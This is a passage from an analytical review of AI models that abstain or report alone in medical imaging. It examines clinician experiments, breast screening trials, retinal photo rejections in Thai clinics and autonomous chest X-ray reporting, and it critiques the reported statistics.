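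The results give little support to the idea that harder thinking made the clinicians worse at diagnosis. The average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, and the median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes in the group with abstention and 19 in the other. The clinicians also missed more conditions that were present but diagnosed fewer that were absent, which suggests that they had become more reluctant to diagnose. A standard measure called d′ separates this reluctance from the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones:

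d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. From the rates in the table, d′ is about 0.89 without AI and 0.91 with abstention, so the clinicians' ability to distinguish the two groups barely changed. With the wrong scores shown, d′ falls to 0.33.

Greater reluctance could result from either a misread message or availability bias. Comparing patients for whom the model gave another condition a high score with patients for whom it did not could help to separate these explanations. If availability bias draws clinicians' attention to the other condition, they should miss the hidden condition more often in the first group. If clinicians read the message as "no", the other scores should matter less.

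Treatment decisions fit this pattern less well. Clinicians missed more necessary treatments but did not give fewer unnecessary ones. Some of the increase in missed treatments could also come from the order of the cases, because those without AI always came first and clinicians may have become less careful towards the end. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because clinicians were randomly assigned to them.

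### What carries over to imaging

These clinicians were not radiologists, and they had other information besides the X-ray. When the model declined to give a score for heart failure, they could still check the patient's history and blood tests. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has less other information but is much better at reading the image, so a refusal could have a larger or smaller effect than it did on these clinicians.

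The closest match in imaging is a chest X-ray model that declines to assess one finding and reports the others. If availability bias caused the misses, a radiologist who sees a high score for an enlarged heart might overlook an effusion that the model declined to assess. A mammography model that declines the whole examination shows no other scores that could distract the radiologist. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs, and a model either gave its whole answer or withheld it. Withholding the answer reduced the harm from wrong advice, but the result is weak evidence about radiologists because the task was so different.

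Even a modest effect would matter in screening. A fall of three percentage points in detection among the referred cancers would have outweighed the difference the Dutch study measured, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed seven points more. The experiment shows that reusing old readings can make a referral rule look safer than it is, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in screening, where cancer is rare and two people read each image.

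### Uncertain scores and radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so they used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the reference standard.

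The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their assessments closer to the model's. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The predictions made them more accurate when the model's score strongly indicated that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the score was in the middle of the range. This result supports hiding uncertain scores and, unlike the result of the respiratory experiment, does not depend on researchers knowing which predictions were wrong.

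Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own judgement:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's score should change the odds of disease, given what the radiologist has already seen. The weight a radiologist gives this evidence is b, and the weight they give their own opinion is d. Both would equal 1 if the radiologist weighed everything correctly. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is called automation neglect and is the opposite of automation bias.

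Giving good advice too little weight would reduce its benefit but would not make readings worse. The harm came from a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks the chance in one patient is 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Compared with the 10% average, the AI's score looks like evidence for disease, raising the odds by a factor of 3.9. With b at 0.26, the radiologist would go from 50% to about 59%. But the AI's score is based on the same X-ray and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, so the radiologist should probably lower that estimate.

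Radiologists can therefore trust a model too little and still be misled by it. They also differ a good deal, and only 48% improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) for the finding that radiologists who judge their own ability more accurately gain more from AI.

### Delegating the whole case

Under Chow's rule, the model either answers or refers the case. Agarwal and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's score, and calculated which of the three was best at each score. They assumed that each reading costs $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy assigned almost every case to the AI when a miss cost less than $100. As the cost of a miss rose, radiologists took part in up to 51% of cases, usually without seeing the score.

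This is a strong argument for giving a case entirely to either the model or a radiologist, but the calculation shares a weakness with the studies of stored images. The radiologists who read without AI did not know that a model might have declined those cases. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that delegation could change what radiologists expect of a case. The exact split of cases also depends on the model, which dates from 2019, and a more accurate one could answer a larger share.

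In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a policy in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to people. The participants were members of the public checking whether statements were true, rather than clinicians. Choosing the right cases to refer mattered much more than showing people the AI's score on them. The combined accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the score on the referred statements and 74.7% when they learned only that 57% of those statements were true, a difference that could be due to chance.

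The same experiment tested a simpler display for use when people make every decision. It showed one of three values instead of the exact score. This did not reduce accuracy, which was 72.5% with three values and 72.3% with exact scores, compared with 68.9% without AI.

### Three zones for a mammogram

In a study presented at the RSNA conference in late 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do tried a similar display on radiologists. Their system, which Hall (2026) describes in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, puts each mammogram into one of three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

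Average sensitivity was 61.7% for unaided reading, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones, although the summary of Hall's article gives the last figure as 93%. The first three percentages match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, and 93% matches 56 out of 60. If the study had only 60 readings of mammograms with cancer, the two conflicting figures would differ by one reading.

Negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who did not have cancer, was 66.4% for unaided reading, 71.1% with standard AI and 94.6% with the zones. About a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so cancer was far more common in the test than in screening. In a screening programme with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, more than 99% of cleared women would not have cancer even with the unaided readers' sensitivity, so the improvement would be much smaller in percentage points.

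The differences in specificity and AUC between guided and unaided reading were not statistically significant. A gain of more than 30 points in sensitivity with no loss of specificity should raise the AUC, so the study was probably too small to measure these differences well. Bahl told Hall that larger reader studies are needed. The overall figures also combine all three zones. If most of the gain came from radiologists following the AI in the rule-in zone, they could still have done worse than usual on the uncertain mammograms. Testing the effect of abstention requires a comparison on those mammograms alone.

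### When the radiologist is unsure

In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), the radiologist, rather than the AI, declines cases, and the AI decides them. Four radiologists with two to five years of experience in mammography each read 300 examinations, of which 60 showed cancer. They recorded an opinion, then saw the AI's output and could revise their opinion. They could also mark an examination as incomplete or probably benign. The researchers counted both of these as uncertain and used the readings to compare five ways of reaching a decision.

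| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% (67.3%) | 83.6% (87.3%) |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's output | 59.0% (70.5%) | 82.4% (86.5%) |
| AI, when the radiologist is unsure | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Whichever is more suspicious | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

(Figures in brackets use the study's other way of counting uncertain answers.)

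The abstract attributes the specificity of 91.1% to the rule that takes the more suspicious opinion, but the results table and discussion attribute it to the rule that lets the AI decide uncertain cases. The second attribution makes more sense, because always taking the more suspicious opinion can only add recalls. Doing so raised the recall rate from 18.9% to 25.8%, while letting the AI decide uncertain cases lowered it to 15.9%.

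How much the AI helped in uncertain cases depends on how the results are counted. Sensitivity rose by almost 16 percentage points on one count but by about three on the other, a difference that could be due to chance. On the second count, letting the AI decide found no more cancers than showing its output to the radiologist. The gain in specificity was more consistent.

Merely showing radiologists the AI's output changed little, although the AI alone found far more cancers than they did. This looks like automation neglect again, but it could also reflect the study's design, since people may be reluctant to change an opinion they have already committed to.

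The researchers applied the rules in the last three rows afterwards, so the radiologists never worked under them. If radiologists knew that software would settle every case they marked uncertain, they might mark more cases that way, or fewer to keep control. The share of uncertain answers already appears to have ranged from 8.5% for one reader to 22.6% for another. A service that let both the radiologist and the software decline would also need a plan for mammograms on which both were unsure, such as a second radiologist.

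### How to show a refusal

The simplest way for software to show that it has declined a case is to display nothing. But if the software normally marks suspicious areas, a radiologist may take an unmarked image to mean that it found none. The lack of a result could also mean that the image never reached the software, as happened to thousands of women in Scotland. Displaying nothing resembles reading without AI only if the radiologist does not expect a result.

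A message removes that ambiguity, but the one in the respiratory experiment did not prevent extra misses. Jabbour and colleagues suggest training clinicians to keep considering the conditions a model has declined. Wording the message so that clinicians know what remains to be done could also help, for example "No result for pneumonia: assess it separately" instead of "the model defers to you".

The message could also give the reason for the refusal, so that a radiologist can avoid treating a technical problem as a clue about the patient. "Too many images" gives no information about whether a woman has cancer, but "uncertain score" might. None of these experiments compared reasons for a refusal, however. Jabbour and colleagues note that explanations of AI predictions have had mixed results and can even lead people to trust a flawed model, so adding a reason may not help.

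The remaining option is to show the score with a warning that it is unreliable. The chest X-ray experiment counts against this because uncertain scores made radiologists less accurate, but those scores carried no such warning. In the fact-checking experiment, scores on referred cases made almost no difference. Showing the scores therefore risks making clinicians less accurate, for little apparent benefit.

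When radiologists learn that a model has declined a case may matter as much as how the message is worded. If they record their own opinion before learning whether the model answered, as they did in the five-way mammography study, a refusal cannot influence that first opinion. They may still change their opinion afterwards, but the service can compare the two versions. Recording an opinion first adds steps, which could use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

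The best display may also change as clinicians get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists using software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when it was right or stopped questioning it, and agreement alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, a radiologist who has relied on a system for two years could interpret an abstention differently from a survey participant who first saw the system ten minutes earlier.

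A better experiment would randomly assign experienced users to read the same declined images with one of the displays or without AI. It would vary the order of the cases and count missed disease separately from false alarms, because most of the change that Jabbour and colleagues found would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

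## Prospective studies in breast screening

In a prospective study, a model runs on examinations as they arrive. Researchers can see how radiologists respond to it, and can order tests for women whom only the model would have recalled. Breast screening has the strongest evidence of this kind, partly because its programmes are large enough to find hundreds of cancers in a year or two. Double reading also helps, because researchers can change or remove the second reading and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram. Where only one radiologist reads each examination, the same experiment would leave some patients without a radiologist's reading.

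All the main studies route mammograms by risk score. A low score leads to fewer readings, and a high score leads to more readings or an alert. Verboom's team used a separate measure of uncertainty with stored mammograms, but none of the main studies does, so they cannot show whether referral based on uncertainty works in a live service.

### Clearing low scores in Córdoba

The study closest to autonomous triage is AITIC, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women. Transpara software assigned each examination a risk category from 1 to 10, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The AI strategy treated examinations in categories 1 to 7 as normal without a human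 reading them, while two radiologists read those in categories 8 to 10 with the software's help. Every examination also had ordinary double reading without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone.

| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with no reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
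| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

A paired design applies both strategies to the same women, so a recall under either one leads to tests that can reveal a cancer the other missed. Of the 252 cancers found, both strategies found 174, double reading alone found 24, and the AI strategy alone found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in examinations that the software had cleared, and 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support and did not recall.

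*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's manufacturer ScreenPoint Medical, wrongly compares the 11 cancers that the AI cleared with the 54 that double reading missed. It should have used the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed in all, which would still favour AI. ScreenPoint also reports that 91% of the cleared cancers (10 of 11) had been spotted by only one of the two ordinary readers, so a single radiologist would probably have missed about five of them.

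The gain of 30 cancers came from the higher-risk examinations, which radiologists read with AI support, because nobody read the cleared ones. Radiologists could have found up to 11 more cancers if they had also read the cleared examinations. Clearing them avoided 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per missed cancer if all 11 were missed. At a minute per reading, that is 60 hours of a radiologist's time for each cancer.

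The cleared women had a cancer rate of 0.55 per 1,000, well below the limit of 2 per 1,000 calculated earlier from invented penalties to illustrate Chow's rule. But Chow's rule applies to each woman's own risk, and women in category 7 probably have a higher risk than women in category 1. The rate is also a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer in the cleared women that both ordinary readers missed.

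### More recalls than the simulations predicted

The recall rate was 14.8% higher under the AI strategy (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval is above the 5% maximum increase that the team had decided in advance to accept, so the AI strategy clearly recalled more women. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says that recall was noninferior.) There were about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers, a yield similar to that of ordinary recalls.

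Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on stored images, with about a million examinations in total. In the triage studies, recalls fell by 11% while cancer detection stayed about the same.

A simulation that clears some examinations and reuses the old readings for the rest can only reduce recalls. In AITIC, radiologists made new readings of the referred examinations, with the software's help. About 21 in 1,000 of these examinations showed cancer, compared with 8 in 1,000 of all examinations. The higher cancer rate or the software's help could have made the radiologists more willing to recall women, but the trial cannot separate their effects because both changed at once.

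### Mammograms and tomosynthesis

The overall results combine two kinds of imaging. In Córdoba, 17,333 women had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had digital breast tomosynthesis, in which a machine takes X-rays from several angles and software combines them into images of thin slices through the breast. The reading workload fell by 62.1% for mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis. With mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, while detection and recall rates were stable with tomosynthesis.

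Nine of the 11 cancers in examinations the software cleared were in tomosynthesis. Judging from the fall in reading, the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,760 mammograms. That gives roughly one known cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. Because the mammography rate is based on only two cancers, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,500 to one in 44,000.

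The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis. Alternatively, radiologists may see more cancers in the slices and so catch more of the software's mistakes, while both radiologists and the software miss similar cancers in ordinary mammograms. Follow-up could help distinguish these explanations, because cancers that both missed should become apparent later.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a study of stored Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations, in which a triage strategy could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the cleared examinations contained 5.6% of the cancers that double reading found. The two studies may differ in software and thresholds, so the gap does not prove that triage performs worse in live use, but a programme should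 not assume that its own results will match the Norwegian ones.

### Interval cancers in Sweden

AITIC could not compare interval cancers between the two strategies because every woman went through both. When double reading found a cancer that the AI strategy had missed, the woman was treated, so nobody could learn whether the cancer would have surfaced before her next screening. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

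MASAI also used Transpara, but one radiologist read each examination in categories 1 to 9, and two read each in category 10. Sossavi and colleagues report that radiologists saw the software's marks only from category 8 upwards, and that women in the top 1% of risk were to be recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. If a tenth of examinations fall in category 10, this routing requires 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

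ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) had an interval cancer over two years, compared with 93 of 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000) in the other group. Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so ecancer's statement that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" is too strong.

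The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the ordinary screening group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the known totals are 420 and 355. Many of the 65 missing from the ordinary screening total are probably still undiagnosed, and later rounds should find them. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case detecting such cancers in the AI group led to unnecessary treatment. Results from the next screening round would help to show how many of the 65 are of each kind.

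At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI. The trial therefore supports replacing two readers with one for most women, but it does not show what would happen without a reader. The 11 cancers that the software cleared in Córdoba amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened, which is a fifth of the interval cancer rate under ordinary reading in Sweden. If all 11 had surfaced between screenings, clearing alone would have produced the full increase in interval cancers that MASAI was designed to rule out. Cancers found earlier through AI support might have offset that increase.

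### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German study of Vara, known as PRAIM, is much larger but did not randomise participants. Programmes at 12 sites screened 463,094 women, and two radiologists read every examination. The "normal" tag appeared in the radiologists' worklist before they opened an examination. The safety net operated after a radiologist had first read the images without help. The software showed an alert and marked a suspicious area only if the radiologist had cleared an examination with a very high score.

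Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about ten times the 20 cancers they found among examinations tagged normal. They may have missed more cancers by rejecting the other alerts, or they may have been right to reject them. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this using two to three years of follow-up.

Cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but these figures depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. Some read the examinations tagged normal in Vara, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked useful features such as zooming all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

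| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction gives most weight to readers who used AI for only some examinations, and accounts for whether the software tagged each examination as normal. It more than doubled the estimated gain in detection and changed the recall rate with AI from higher to slightly lower than the rate without it.

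Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on a comparison where AI should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). The small difference is reassuring, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate bias. The correction also treats all untagged examinations alike. If radiologists moved the most worrying ones to their usual software, the study would probably understate the number of cancers found with AI.

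PRAIM also provides a second estimate of how many cancers clearing would miss. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, or one in about 4,300. In the AI group, the rate was one in about 7,700. It may have been lower because radiologists who saw the tag looked less carefully. However, they sent a similar share of tagged examinations to a consensus conference and recalled slightly more of the women, which doesn't suggest complacency. Chance or the way radiologists chose their cases could also explain the difference. The rate for mammograms in Córdoba, one in about 5,400, lies between these two but rests on only two cancers.

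Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI. Leaving out the tagged examinations, 59.4% of the total, would save only about 46% of reading time, because they took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 for the others. The calculation assumes radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before, but recalls in Córdoba suggest they might not.

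### Live tests in Scotland and London

A service can try AI without removing a human reader, as in the Scottish study, GEMINI, where the software could only add a review. De Vries and colleagues report that reviewers recalled 55 of the 1,345 women the software flagged and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Most reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Reviewers most often dismissed a warning because the woman's earlier mammograms looked the same, which the software could not check.

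The team used the same data to simulate ways of reducing workload. In its main workflow, the software replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first that the woman need not be recalled, and the additional review remains. This would find 10.4% more cancers and reduce the number of readings by 19% to 31%, depending on how many people do each review. A person still reads every mammogram, so the simulation does not estimate the effect of letting software clear women without a reader.

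Those savings apply only to examinations with an AI result, and 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended had one. A 31% saving among these women is about 19% across everyone who attended. Without the computer fault that stopped thousands of images from reaching the software, the overall saving would have been about 28%.

In the live phase of the NHS evaluation of Google's system, the software read 9,266 examinations at 12 London sites, but its results did not affect anyone's care. The team had set the software's thresholds using images from around 2016. They wanted its recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and checked the rate after about two weeks.

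| | Software | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold only just met the target at the first service and missed it by a wide margin at the second. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* points to newer machines as one cause. On stored images, the software recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer model and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. The mix of cases had also changed, and human readers were recalling fewer healthy women than before. The software still ranked examinations about as well as it had on the old images, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts on both sets, so the problem was mainly where the thresholds fell on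 its scoring scale.

The team could spot this quickly because excess recalls show up within days. If a new machine lowered the scores in a service that clears women without a reader, any additional missed cancers would surface only over the following years. The service could monitor the share of examinations it clears, but a change in that share would not show whether the cleared women had cancer. In Córdoba, the scores were on the cautious side. Transpara categories 1 to 7 included 63.6% of examinations, whereas they would have included 70% if each category held a tenth.

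### From one reader to none

In all five studies, at least one person read each examination, including those with the lowest scores. The studies differ in how much evidence they can provide about removing that last reader.

| Study | Readers of the lowest-scoring examinations | Evidence on clearing them unread |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC | Two, without AI | 11 cancers in 19,917 examinations |
| PRAIM | Two, some of whom saw the tag | 45 cancers in 262,055 examinations |
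| MASAI | One | Indirect: interval cancers with one reader |
| GEMINI | Two | None: simulations kept the first reader |
| Google's system | Two | Indirect: thresholds can shift between sites and over time |

AITIC gives the cleaner estimate because its ordinary readers worked without AI, while PRAIM included far more women. Neither count includes cancers that the software and the radiologists all missed. Clearing those women's mammograms without a radiologist reading them would not have delayed their diagnoses, but it would have left no radiologist's reading to review afterwards. There could be many such cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the Norwegian comparison of two software versions, reports that only about 45% of interval cancers had the top score of 10 on either version.

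A direct test would randomly assign low-scoring examinations to be read by one radiologist or by none, then count the interval cancers in each group. If 1 in 1,000 women with low-scoring examinations had an interval cancer when a radiologist read the mammogram, and 1.2 in 1,000 did when no one read it, the trial would need about 430,000 of these women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

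EDITH, a British trial and the largest now under way, began recruiting in November 2026 and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) says that EDITH will test whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram, so a person will still read every one. British women are screened every three years, compared with every two in Córdoba, so a missed cancer has an extra year to grow before the next screening.

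## Systems in routine use that reject images or report alone

In every large prospective study of breast screening, at least one person read each mammogram. Regulators have nevertheless authorised software that gives a final result without a clinician looking at the image. They did so for retinal photographs in 2018, chest X-rays in 2022 and screening mammograms in September 2026. The safety of these products depends on declining cases, so it matters what happens to patients whose cases they decline.

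### Retinal photographs too poor to grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. IDx-DR, which looks for it in photographs taken in primary care, received US authorisation in April 2018. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. IDx-DR returns either a result, which no clinician interprets, or a message that the images are not good enough. Like the Scottish rule on the number of mammographic views, this message depends on the images and not on how hard the diagnosis is.

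Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the effects of such refusals in 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system for the same disease. The team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks later, whereas the software could produce one while the patient waited. Doctors also tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and several nurses hoped the software would support them.

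Google trained the software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review, writing about the study by Beede and colleagues, reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told these patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't get time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections made the queues worse. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., staff screened only ten in the first two hours.

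The share of patients with a rejected image can be higher than the share of images rejected. If a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and the software rejects 21% of photographs at random, 38% of patients will have at least one rejected. Poor light would often spoil both of a patient's photographs, so the real share of patients would probably be lower.

The old system was slow, but it required a trip only if an ophthalmologist had looked at the photograph and thought one necessary. Under the new system, a patient could have to travel because the AI had rejected a photograph that an ophthalmologist might have been able to read. For those patients, abstention was worse than having no AI. In terms of Chow's rule, the quality threshold was set as if a referral cost little, but patients paid for it in fares and lost wages. Sending rejected photographs to the remote ophthalmologist first would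 have kept the old safeguard and reserved the trip for eyes that neither the AI nor the ophthalmologist could assess.

Published totals can hide this problem. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, 31.5% received a referral. That figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images. The total therefore doesn't show whether a clinic needs better lighting or a better camera to reduce ungradable images, or more eye specialists to treat disease.

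A quality threshold will tend to reject retinal photographs of older people more often, because cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs and become more common with age. A cataract is also a reason to see an eye specialist, so an ungradable retinal photograph can be a clue about the patient, which an extra mammogram image usually isn't.

### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, removes a chest X-ray from the radiologist's worklist when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*).

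The Swedish company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April. ChestLink has a European certificate in class IIb (medium-to-high risk), which permits sale throughout the European Economic Area. Sectra said in March that it was seeking approvals in more markets, but neither of its announcements mentions clearance in the United States. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British radiation rules still require a human to sign off every report, so hospitals there cannot use ChestLink to report alone.

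MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* describes how ChestLink is introduced at a hospital in stages. Oxipit first runs the software on the hospital's stored X-rays to estimate how many it could clear. Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists then check its live reports before it reports alone. This local testing could catch a threshold that worked elsewhere but does not suit the hospital's patients.

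Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard. The software cleared 120 normal X-rays, which were 28% of the normal ones but only 7.8% of the total, because most patients had abnormal X-rays. Among outpatients, who are generally healthier, it cleared 11.6% of all X-rays as normal, according to RSNA (2023).

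The software also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but one in 13 of the 130 X-rays it cleared was abnormal. The hospitals' own radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, or 93.5% for critical findings. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it sent 309 of the 429 normal X-rays to a radiologist, and sending every X-ray would give a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists writing routine reports may also leave out a harmless old scar that a research panel would record. But harmless omissions are unlikely to explain all 39 critical findings that the reports missed.

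AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British study that compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The software cleared 9,821, or about 12%. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of those, of which 15 were clinically significant, or about one in 650 cleared X-rays. These figures would not include abnormalities that both the software and the clinician missed. The measured saving in hospitals is therefore below Oxipit's range.

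It can be far larger where most people are healthy. A clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, review 11 studies of various products. The counts they give for three of them give very different impressions of success.

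| Setting | X-rays that were abnormal | X-rays cleared | Abnormal among those cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 | 0.9% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Very few of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal, but only one in 334 would have been abnormal if every image had been cleared without any software. The Danish system missed a smaller share of the abnormal X-rays, but a larger share of those it cleared were abnormal. A hospital needs both error rates, along with the prevalence of abnormal X-rays, to compare products.

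The review's summary lists the Danish tool as clearing 28% of X-rays, but that is the share of normal X-rays, whereas the other entries are shares of all X-rays. The lowest figure in the review should therefore be 8.5%, not 15%. Vasilev and colleagues also highlight a Russian study, with the same first author, in which the software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and raised no false alarms. For that to be true, 45% of the people at preventive check-ups must have had an abnormality, although the review's introduction puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. Probably every X-ray the software did not clear was counted as abnormal, in which case the specificity of 100% means very little. I would not rely on that study to support the review's conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice.

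There is also no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash and colleagues describe one study that counted X-rays as "normal" only if they showed no abnormalities, including chronic changes, and classed those with only minor findings separately as "unremarkable". A definition that covered both groups would let the same model clear more X-rays. Nash and colleagues also point out that a radiologist's report has to take account of why the doctor asked for the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software that uses only the image could correctly classify the X-ray as normal and still give false reassurance.

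### When a whole site stops answering

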